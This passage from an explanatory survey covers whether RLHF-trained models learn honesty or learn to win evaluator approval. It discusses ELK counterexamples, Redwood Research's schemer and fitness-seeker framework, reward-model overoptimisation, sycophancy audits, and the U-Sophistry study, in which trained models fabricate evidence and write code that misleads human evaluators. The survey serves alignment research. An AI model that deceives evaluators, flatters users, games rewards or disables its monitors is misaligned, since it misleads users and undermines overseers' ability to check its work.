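A reporter called the direct translator maps the predictor's internal variables onto human concepts. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator ignores most of the internal variables. It takes the sequence of actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

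| What happens to the diamond | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the vault | The diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Stolen in plain view | An empty pedestal | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| Stolen after camera tampering | The diamond | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

Only cases like the first two rows occur in training, so the two reporters have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues looked for a regulariser, meaning an extra penalty on some property of the network, that would make training prefer the direct translator. They played both sides of a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a world where that method produces the human simulator. The breaker's world doesn't have to be likely, because the researchers wanted a method that would work however the network developed. A successful counterexample therefore shows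 that a method isn't guaranteed to work, which is much weaker than showing that it would usually fail.

A penalty on complexity might favour honesty while the predictor is small, but past some point the direct translator becomes more complex than the human simulator. The human simulator must contain a person's entire picture of the world, which has a fixed size. The direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms, but these definitions get longer as the predictor becomes larger and stranger. If the predictor represents everything as atoms or fields, even counting the people in a room could take a long chain of definitions.

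A penalty on computation looked more promising, because the human simulator has to reason through the evidence as a person would, while the direct translator can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached. The breaker answers that human-style reasoning may take little computation on the training questions. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that well-chosen harder questions would give the direct translator a lasting speed advantage.

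They also considered penalising a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculation to answer. The human simulator seems to need the finished footage, which the predictor calculates last, whereas the theft appears earlier. However, suppose a thief first fixes the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. The predictor then establishes that people will believe the diamond is safe before it establishes whether it is. A reporter penalised for waiting can stop at that point and answer "safe".

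Despite all these counterexamples, Christiano put the chance that the problem could be solved even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Smoothness and gradual change

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the vault problem, offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes. The winning ideas survived the counterexamples it had already published, but it then described new counterexamples that defeated them.

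One winning idea was to require a reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a thief hides a theft by raising a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each later attempt. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video, so a viewer sees nothing odd. The theft is almost the same as on the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers, but the human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and none on the tenth. Training could penalise this jump by searching for pairs of cases where the predictor's internal state is nearly the same but the reporter's answers are very different.

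However, a small change inside the predictor can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" is a tiny change to its internal state that can reverse a sentence's meaning. The honest reporter's answers should then change abruptly, so the penalty would fall on the honest reporter. Training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly might not help either, since a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center had found no definition of smoothness that avoided these problems.

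Another winning idea was to train a series of increasingly strong predictors, each with its own reporter, and to penalise large changes from one reporter to the next. With a very simple predictor, direct translation may well be the easiest way to answer questions. Each upgrade then requires only a small correction to an honest reporter, while switching to simulating people always requires a change of at least some fixed size. The center noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason. They expect a system that becomes honest early in training to stay honest, because keeping it honest takes smaller updates than making it dishonest.

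The center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a new way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, a simulation in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, patterns called gliders travel across the grid. A predictor could track every cell, or it could track gliders as objects. If it starts to mix a little glider-based prediction into a cell-based method, its predictions change only slightly, but an honest reporter suddenly needs a whole second set of translations. Adding a human simulator for the new part could be easier. The reporter would then be honest about whatever the predictor represented in the old way and would simulate people for everything else. An audit that covered only the older kind of knowledge would not reveal the problem.

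These counterexamples all assume that direct translation is more complex than simulating a person. If it is simpler in the networks developers actually train, an ordinary preference for simple solutions could be enough to favour it.

### What reinforcement strengthens

There is also reason to doubt that reinforcement learning finds the approval objective, even where that objective would score higher. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner points out that many goals go along with reward, and he also argues from how updates work. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an agent each time it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the update strengthens the computations that led to the action, which are about rubbish, bins and how to move. It does not strengthen any thought about the button, because no such thought contributed to the action.

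The agent may later learn what the button does. By then, Turner argues, its decisions come from computations that steer it towards putting rubbish in bins. Pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and leave more rubbish on the floor, so the agent has a reason not to press it.

Theorems show that some reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but only if the agent tries every action often enough. Turner points out that an agent that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself. Similarly, training cannot reward a particular persuasive falsehood if the language model never writes it.

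*when is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply to Turner's argument by the pseudonymous writer gwern, who says that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This seems right for a system that chooses actions by searching for those with the highest predicted reward. Turner later added a note that the original essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, without such a search. These methods include PPO, which developers often use for RLHF.

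The essay also conceded that broad training might weaken the conclusion. If an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, success at either could reinforce thoughts about reward, while only success at mazes reinforces maze-specific skills.

### Models that already know about reward

Turner's story about the button depends on the agent learning about rubbish before it learns about reward. Pretraining reverses that order for a language model, which reads about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before it receives any reward. Turner has since dropped the argument based on learning order for this reason, and now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will pursue reward directly. A model may also have read many claims that clever AI systems always chase reward, and start chasing it because it believes it is a clever AI system.

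Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. But only a narrow kind of system would refute this prediction. Turner does not count a model that hard-codes the answers to a set of tests as a counterexample, because it has found an unintended way to score highly and may not value the score itself. A model could likewise give evaluators whatever they will approve, true or false, without trying to seize control of its reward. The prediction could therefore hold even if many models had the approval objective.

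Pretraining also makes honest answering easier to learn. A language model learns to use human words and concepts long before it gets any feedback, so it may already be able to do much of the translation that worried Christiano. Christiano and colleagues accepted that language models might do most of their thinking in human concepts, though they also saw structures inside the models that nobody could recognise. But predicting text that people wrote also gives the model plenty of practice at the human simulator's task, so both policies become easier to learn, and it isn't obvious which benefits more.

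### Can small steps keep a model honest?

One reply to Cotra's claim that playing the training game earns the most reward is that training may never reach a model that plays it well. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, changes the weights a little at a time. If a model's skill at manipulating people grows smoothly as its weights change, training must produce a bad manipulator before a good one. If evaluators catch the bad manipulator, it will score worse than a model that doesn't try to manipulate them, and training will steer away from manipulation before the model becomes good at it.

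Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer earns nothing extra, a successful deception earns 1 point, and a detected deception loses 9. A model that succeeds 10% of the time loses 8 points per attempt on average, so training makes attempts rarer. Deception earns more than honesty only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time, and a model that has stopped attempting it gets no practice at it. This works only if evaluators reliably catch clumsy attempts, perhaps by setting traps or sending a random sample of answers to a more careful evaluator.

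However, skill might not grow slowly enough for this. A mathematically smooth change can still be very steep, and a model with a memory can learn a lot between updates. Honest tasks can also teach the skills that deception needs. To correct someone's misunderstanding of science, for example, a model must work out what the person believes and explain things persuasively. Training on honest explanations could therefore raise the chance of a successful deception from 10% to 95% without rewarding a single attempt. A model that chooses actions by their expected reward might repeatedly reject deception as too risky, then start once the odds had improved.

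This rejoinder assumes that the model chooses actions by their expected reward. A model that answers honestly out of habit never calculates expected reward, however good its odds become. So the small-steps argument is somewhat convincing if honest habits form before planning for reward, and barely convincing if they form after.

Even if it holds, the argument covers only behaviour that evaluators punish when a model does it badly. If evaluators share a popular misconception, a model can repeat it without any skill in deception and receive full reward on its first attempt. A little flattery usually does not lower the score either. An honest model can start making these errors without first losing reward, so training in small steps does not protect against them.

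### Motivations that score equally well

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris introduced the behavioral selection model, a framework for predicting which motivations an AI system will have after training. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, summarises and extends it. The framework treats a model's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern is fit to the extent that the actions it causes during training preserve its influence once the model is in use.

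Mallen and Shlegeris draw this as a graph of causes and effects. A pattern influences actions, and the actions have results such as a passed test or a satisfied user. Those results lead to reward, the reward strengthens the pattern, and the pattern then has influence after deployment. That influence has further effects in turn, such as long-term power. A pattern can aim at different points along this chain:

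| Motivation | What it aims at | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kludge | A mixture of things that usually lead to reward | Hard-coding test answers, agreeing with the user |
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence after deployment, for its own sake | Doing whatever the grader scores highest |
| Schemer | Something that influence after deployment makes possible | Scoring well now in order to gain power later |

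The best versions of all three behave the same way during training, including by exploiting any test flaw that raises the score. Selection on behaviour therefore can't separate them, though they could act very differently in new situations. A kludge would keep the habits it learned in training, while a schemer might begin to disable the systems that monitor it.

They are separated by what Redwood Research calls implicit priors, which play the same part as the simplicity and speed penalties in the vault problem. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies everywhere, so every kind of training task can reinforce it, which gives them an advantage over a kludge of many local habits. A schemer, however, also has to keep working out that a high score serves its further goal, and be ready to stop seeking one when it doesn't. Training never uses that readiness to stop, so it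 might disappear or never form, which would favour the fitness-seeker. These considerations are plausible, but their sizes have not been measured, and Redwood Research says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

The intended objective belongs near the start of the chain, since doing the task properly usually leads to reward. It is as fit as the others only if the evaluator makes no learnable errors. Otherwise it loses some reward, and how much depends on how training is set up. Some methods can bring well-intentioned motivations close to the maximum reward.

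Ties also occur among the fitness-seekers. One pattern might pursue the total reward for an episode (a set of actions that share a reward), while another pursues only the reward that follows its current action. When a single reward arrives at the end, as is standard with language models, the two behave identically. Another pattern might aim to be deployed, even if that means getting less reward. Redwood Research warns that if developers notice reward-seekers and train them away, deployment-seekers may remain, and they are harder to detect.

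Mallen has since stressed that people too readily infer a motive from reward hacking alone. He also wishes he had said more about what the framework leaves out. It ignores the possibility that AI systems will reflect on their own motivations and change them, which he thinks might matter most. And just as culture explains much of what people want today, motivations may keep changing after deployment if AI systems acquire better memories and communicate more with one another.

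### When one general strategy overtakes many local ones

A toy model shows how much the variety of training tasks could matter. Let $p$ be the probability that a language model reasons about reward when it attempts a task. Let $S$ be its average score, between 0 and 1, when it does so, and $L$ its average score when it relies on skills specific to that kind of task. Its expected reward is

$$R = pS + (1-p)L$$

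Suppose there are $n$ equally difficult kinds of task. The habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully from each kind to the others, while local skill doesn't carry over at all. If we hold $S$ fixed for simplicity, following the gradient of the reward gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = n\,p(1-p)(S-L), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{L}{1-L} = (1-p)\,L(1-L)$$

The left-hand equation describes how the habit spreads. It grows while $S$ is greater than $L$, but very slowly at first, because a habit that rarely appears is rarely rewarded. The right-hand equation describes how local skill improves whenever the model uses it. The outcome depends on which grows faster. If local skill catches up while the habit is still rare, reasoning about reward loses its advantage and disappears. If the habit becomes common early, the model hardly uses its local skills and they stop improving.

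The number of kinds of task, $n$, appears only in the left-hand equation. With a fixed amount of training, a model trained on more kinds of task gets less practice at each one, but it practises the general habit on all of them. For $S = 0.8$, the table gives the approximate number of kinds needed before the model reasons about reward more than half the time.

| Starting rate of reasoning about reward | Local skill starts at 0.5 | Local skill starts at 0.7 |
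|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 770 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 7,600 |

A habit that starts out ten times rarer needs about ten times as many kinds of task to take over. Starting with more local skill also delays the takeover considerably, because the habit then has a smaller advantage and less time to use it. The broad pattern is the same in more elaborate simulations, where tasks differ and reasoning about reward also improves with practice.

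The exact numbers mean little, since nobody has measured these quantities in a real training run. The equations also assume that reasoning about reward uses no resources and doesn't depend on local skill. But a model that knows a grader wants a correct proof still has to be able to write one.

A more serious gap for the choice between objectives is that the toy model contains only one general strategy. "Work out what the user wants and do it" also applies to every kind of task, and it scores just as well wherever the evaluator judges correctly. Varied training would then favour general strategies over local habits without favouring approval over honesty. A model that has already learned to follow instructions probably starts out trying to help much more often than it thinks about graders, and the table suggests that such a head start matters a lot. But where evaluators make learnable errors,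 the honest strategy can never score quite as well, so there is always some pressure towards reasoning about reward. Højmark and colleagues have since found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking in real models.

### Counting the ways to go wrong

Some people predict what training will find by counting possible goals. They argue that many different goals could lead a schemer to behave well during training, while developers intended only a few. So if training picks some goal that fits the data, they conclude, it will probably pick a schemer's.

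*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should nearly always overfit, because far more networks memorise a training set than learn the pattern behind it. The essay describes a classifier for which many nearby settings of the weights give almost perfect accuracy in training but less than 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training avoided all of these settings and reached 98.5% on new examples, so the number of bad solutions was a very poor guide to the chance of finding one.

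Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose version of the argument the essay quotes, had himself cautioned that counting is not enough without some account of what neural networks tend to learn. Defenders of counting reply that it can still give a reasonable starting guess. They argue that someone who knew nothing about how networks learn should have taken overfitting seriously, then changed their mind when they saw the results.

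Such results are harder to get when the question is whether a model learns to be honest or to win approval. Researchers could see that their classifier had not overfitted because they had correct labels for the new examples, but developers who have only an evaluator's labels can't make that check.

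## How far do reward models' scores part from the quality of answers?

Measuring how far a reward model's scores diverge from the quality of answers takes many human judgements, which are expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges. They could get its score for any answer, so they could track how that score changed as they pushed up the score from a different reward model.

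### A model in place of people

As a stand-in for human evaluators, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores as the true reward and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a language model against each of these proxies.

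They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, so a larger $n$ means stronger optimisation. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

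To measure how far a policy had moved, Gao and colleagues used $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking from 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a $d$ of about 2.4. If the gold score starts at zero, it closely follows these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

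The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $a$ reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ reflects how much the proxy's flaws lower that score as the policy moves away from its starting point.

The best-of-n curve has slope $a - 2bd$, so it peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gold score is $a^2/4b$. At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which means picking from about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

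Random noise in the proxy would not normally make the gold score fall as selection gets stronger. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would still rise, but by less than the proxy score. A fall requires errors that grow as answers become less like those in the training comparisons. For example, longer answers might be better among the answers people compared, and the proxy might then give high scores to answers far longer than anyone wants.

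Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and more comparisons also helped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much more comparisons help, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as their theory predicted, although $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ from its value at 1,000 comparisons takes a trillion comparisons, so this growth is very slow. The theory also implies that ten times as much data lets a policy move only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence before it risks overoptimisation.

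These experiments show how a proxy departs from the gold model, not how either departs from good answers, because the gold score also comes from a model. If the gold model overvalues flattery, the experiments count flattery as quality. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They also warn that reward models' errors may be correlated, and a proxy that shares the gold model's errors will look better than it is. Aouad and colleagues likewise leave tests with human preferences to future work.

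### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

Developers usually limit overoptimisation with a KL penalty. At strength $\beta$, a one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question. The truthful one starts out nine times as likely as the flattering one, but the reward model gives flattery one extra point. The final odds of flattery are then

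$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times e^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, the odds that the model flatters are 0.82 to 1, a probability of about 45%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the odds to about 2,450 to 1.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Flattery starts at 10% | Flattery starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | above 99.9% | 69% |

The penalty reduces the effect of the extra point, especially when the starting model rarely flatters, but flattery still becomes more common at every penalty strength. A stronger penalty also limits improvements. If the extra point had gone to a better answer that started at 10%, it too would reach only 23% with $\beta$ at 1.

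A weak KL penalty can turn a slight preference among evaluators into a strong tendency in the model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward lead of only 0.22 points raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that lead means people choose the flattering answer about 55% of the time.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At any distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

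### What accuracy on pairs leaves out

Most benchmarks for reward models measure how often the model scores the better of two answers higher. A rare flaw hardly affects this measure. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a fault that earns it the reward model's highest scores. A random pair contains such an answer about 0.2% of the time, so the fault lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if a developer samples 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer will be faulty about 63% of the time.

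Recent studies have found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is often a poor predictor of how well a policy trained with it will perform. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes training policies with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on another benchmark, CARE, explained over 60%. *R-Align* (2026) tests reward models that write out their reasons. On three benchmarks, the correlation between these models' accuracy and the trained policies' performance was at most 0.38. On one of the three, a measure that also took the reasons into account had a correlation of 0.95, which suggests that the models reached some correct verdicts through faulty reasoning.

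For counselling dialogues, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.63 between reward models' scores on RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark, and the quality of the best-of-n answers they select, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some ranking errors do no harm, so *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting each error by the damage it would do in training. This weighted measure usually predicts performance better than plain accuracy does, but its correlation with performance can still be weak.

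### Length and confidence

Audits that test one feature at a time reveal more about what reward models overvalue. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art. They tested for length bias using school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words, while the other two kinds averaged under 190. A reward model that scores answers by correctness should rank the concise and padded correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

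Of five reward models tested, the oldest did no better than chance at choosing the correct answer when it was concise, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models, by contrast, were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When the hedge was added to the correct answer instead, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for sounding certain whether or not its answer is correct.

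Some of these preferences come from people, but others arise in the reward model, and more careful labelling would not fix those. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares four reward models' choices with people's on answers altered to show a particular feature. The choices differed about 15% of the time for structured formatting, which people also like, but more than 50% of the time for vagueness and jargon. The mismatch was also substantial for length and sycophancy.

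A policy can quickly find weaknesses in its reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a language model trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score largely by writing longer answers. Answer lengths stayed much steadier when the reward model had 72 billion parameters.

Removing one bias from a reward model may shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length alone can redirect optimisation towards other features, most probably sycophancy and expressed confidence, because reward models rely on several features that tend to occur together. It also cites work in which two length corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

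### Agreement with the user

Agreement is harder to audit than length, because a good answer should agree with a user who is right. The best-known attempt is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which used 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and closeness to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices.

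The regression predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant released in 2023. They wrote or collected 266 popular misconceptions and had a user state each one. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a short correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who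 couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The 95% figure overstates how strongly the reward model favors agreement. A similar reward model had picked the sycophantic answers as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the short corrections gave no explanation, so much of the preference may have been for detail and polish. A fairer comparison used different reward models to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have picked one about 25% of the time, because in those cases the model had written nothing better.

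Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model made the result less likely to repeat the user's mistakes or adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must also have contributed.

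A later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates warranted from unwarranted agreement with users. It used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer endorsed them. The study covered hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena (where members of the public vote between two models' answers) and Community Alignment (with annotators from five countries). The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

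| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

These figures suggest that people don't simply reward flattery. In two of the datasets, much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right, and the third shows hardly any preference. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its voters favoured agreement most strongly where the user's moral or personal claim was invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a preference for warranted agreement could cause trouble, because a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn that agreement is good in general.

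The difference may come partly from who rates the answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer answers that share it. Chatbot Arena works this way. But the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and annotators, so the comparison doesn't test the conjecture.

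Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove a bias toward sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Google's model Gemma ranked answers according to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to those rankings still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

### When optimisation amplifies agreement

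Shapira and colleagues also worked out when training on such scores makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and sort the starting model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. With $r$ for an answer's reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy agrees more often than the starting model exactly when

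$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\big]$$

When the penalty is strong, whether training increases agreement depends on whether agreeing answers or corrections have the higher average reward. When it is weak, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user half the time and corrects them the other half. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers are clumsy and score 0, and the rest are persuasive and score 3, so the average agreeing answer scores only 0.3. With the penalty's strength, $\beta$, at 2, training reduces agreement from 50% to 45%. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it raises agreement to 85%, nearly all of it persuasive. A developer who tested only $\beta = 2$ would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

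Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. With best-of-n sampling, the selected answers became more sycophantic on those prompts as $n$ grew, and less sycophantic on the others. A policy optimised against these reward models would therefore learn to agree with the user on a large minority of such prompts.

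Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested amplification with an automated judge. They searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and trained a small Llama model with scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each one. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The effect is modest, given that they chose the values to produce it. For values chosen at random, the difference was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

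### Exploitation without a picture of the evaluator

Together, these studies make a strong case that optimisation exploits flaws in reward models, but they don't show that the policy represents its evaluator. Best-of-n sampling produces both overoptimisation and rising sycophancy without changing the language model's weights. The model therefore learns nothing about the reward model as $n$ rises from 1 to 1,000, and both effects come from selecting among its answers.

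Reinforcement learning changes the weights, but it could produce the same result by strengthening habits that score well, such as writing at length or opening with agreement. Sensitivity to the user's opinions also doesn't imply that the model has any concept of an evaluator. The user's views are in the prompt, and the evaluator may be someone else. In Sharma and colleagues' study, for example, the crowdworkers were not the people who held the misconceptions. To distinguish a habit of agreeing from an attempt to please the evaluator, an experimenter would have to keep the user's opinion fixed and change what the model believes about who is grading it.

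## Does human-feedback training make models more convincing without making them more correct?

A policy that exploits its reward model may still not fool people. If an answer scores highly because it is three times too long, anyone who reads it can see the problem. The problem is much harder to notice when a policy learns, from a flawed proxy, to give wrong answers that human evaluators accept as correct.

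Wen and colleagues used human evaluators to test for an effect they called "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended"). In U-Sophistry, a model gets better at convincing people that it is right when it is wrong, even though its developers use ordinary rewards and never ask for misleading answers.

### People judging the outputs

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known correct answers. QuALITY is a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. For each question, they kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34 per problem.

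They trained one 7-billion-parameter model for each task, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. For the questions, they tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments, and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was the check with two simple tests described earlier. This check correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

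Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

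Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved in any of them. The last column shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs (the false-positive rate), counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
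| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, and their error rate rose much more than approval did. Since correctness hardly changed, the arguments must have led them to reject more right answers as well as accept more wrong ones. In the other two settings, approval and error rose by similar amounts, and nearly all of the change came from evaluators accepting more wrong outputs.

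Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% on the programs, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the results. With only ten evaluators, though, the programming result barely reached statistical significance. Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

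Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the same problems. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose far less than with the flawed rewards. This control suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### How wrong answers got through

The evaluators explained their verdicts, so we can see what persuaded them. Before reinforcement learning, the model often argued badly for its wrong answers. It might defend option A at length and then choose B, or invent a quotation that had nothing to do with the question. After it, the model still invented evidence, but the evidence supported its answer. In one case it made up official-looking statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator cited those statistics as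 the reason for agreeing.

Invented evidence convinces evaluators because checking it takes effort. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a 2026 study of fabricated references, points out that evaluators must check an answer's references to tell whether it is sourced or only looks sourced, and that the usual ways of collecting preferences don't include this check.

After training, incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators found them hard to read and relied on tests instead. For one problem, the earlier model's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests, and the evaluator found its mistake by reading it. The later model's program passed 32.6%, but it passed all three tests the evaluator wrote, and the evaluator accepted it. Although those tests were not used in training, the model had learned to handle the kind of simple input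 that people tend to try.

Researchers had previously used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it. A similar probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cautions that a probe trained on one kind of deception may not transfer to another, so such a failure doesn't rule out an internal signal that the network's answer is wrong.

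### The missing story

To build on this study, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll first reran its code for the questions with the general reward model. As in the original study, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models each chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before reinforcement learning, the model answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

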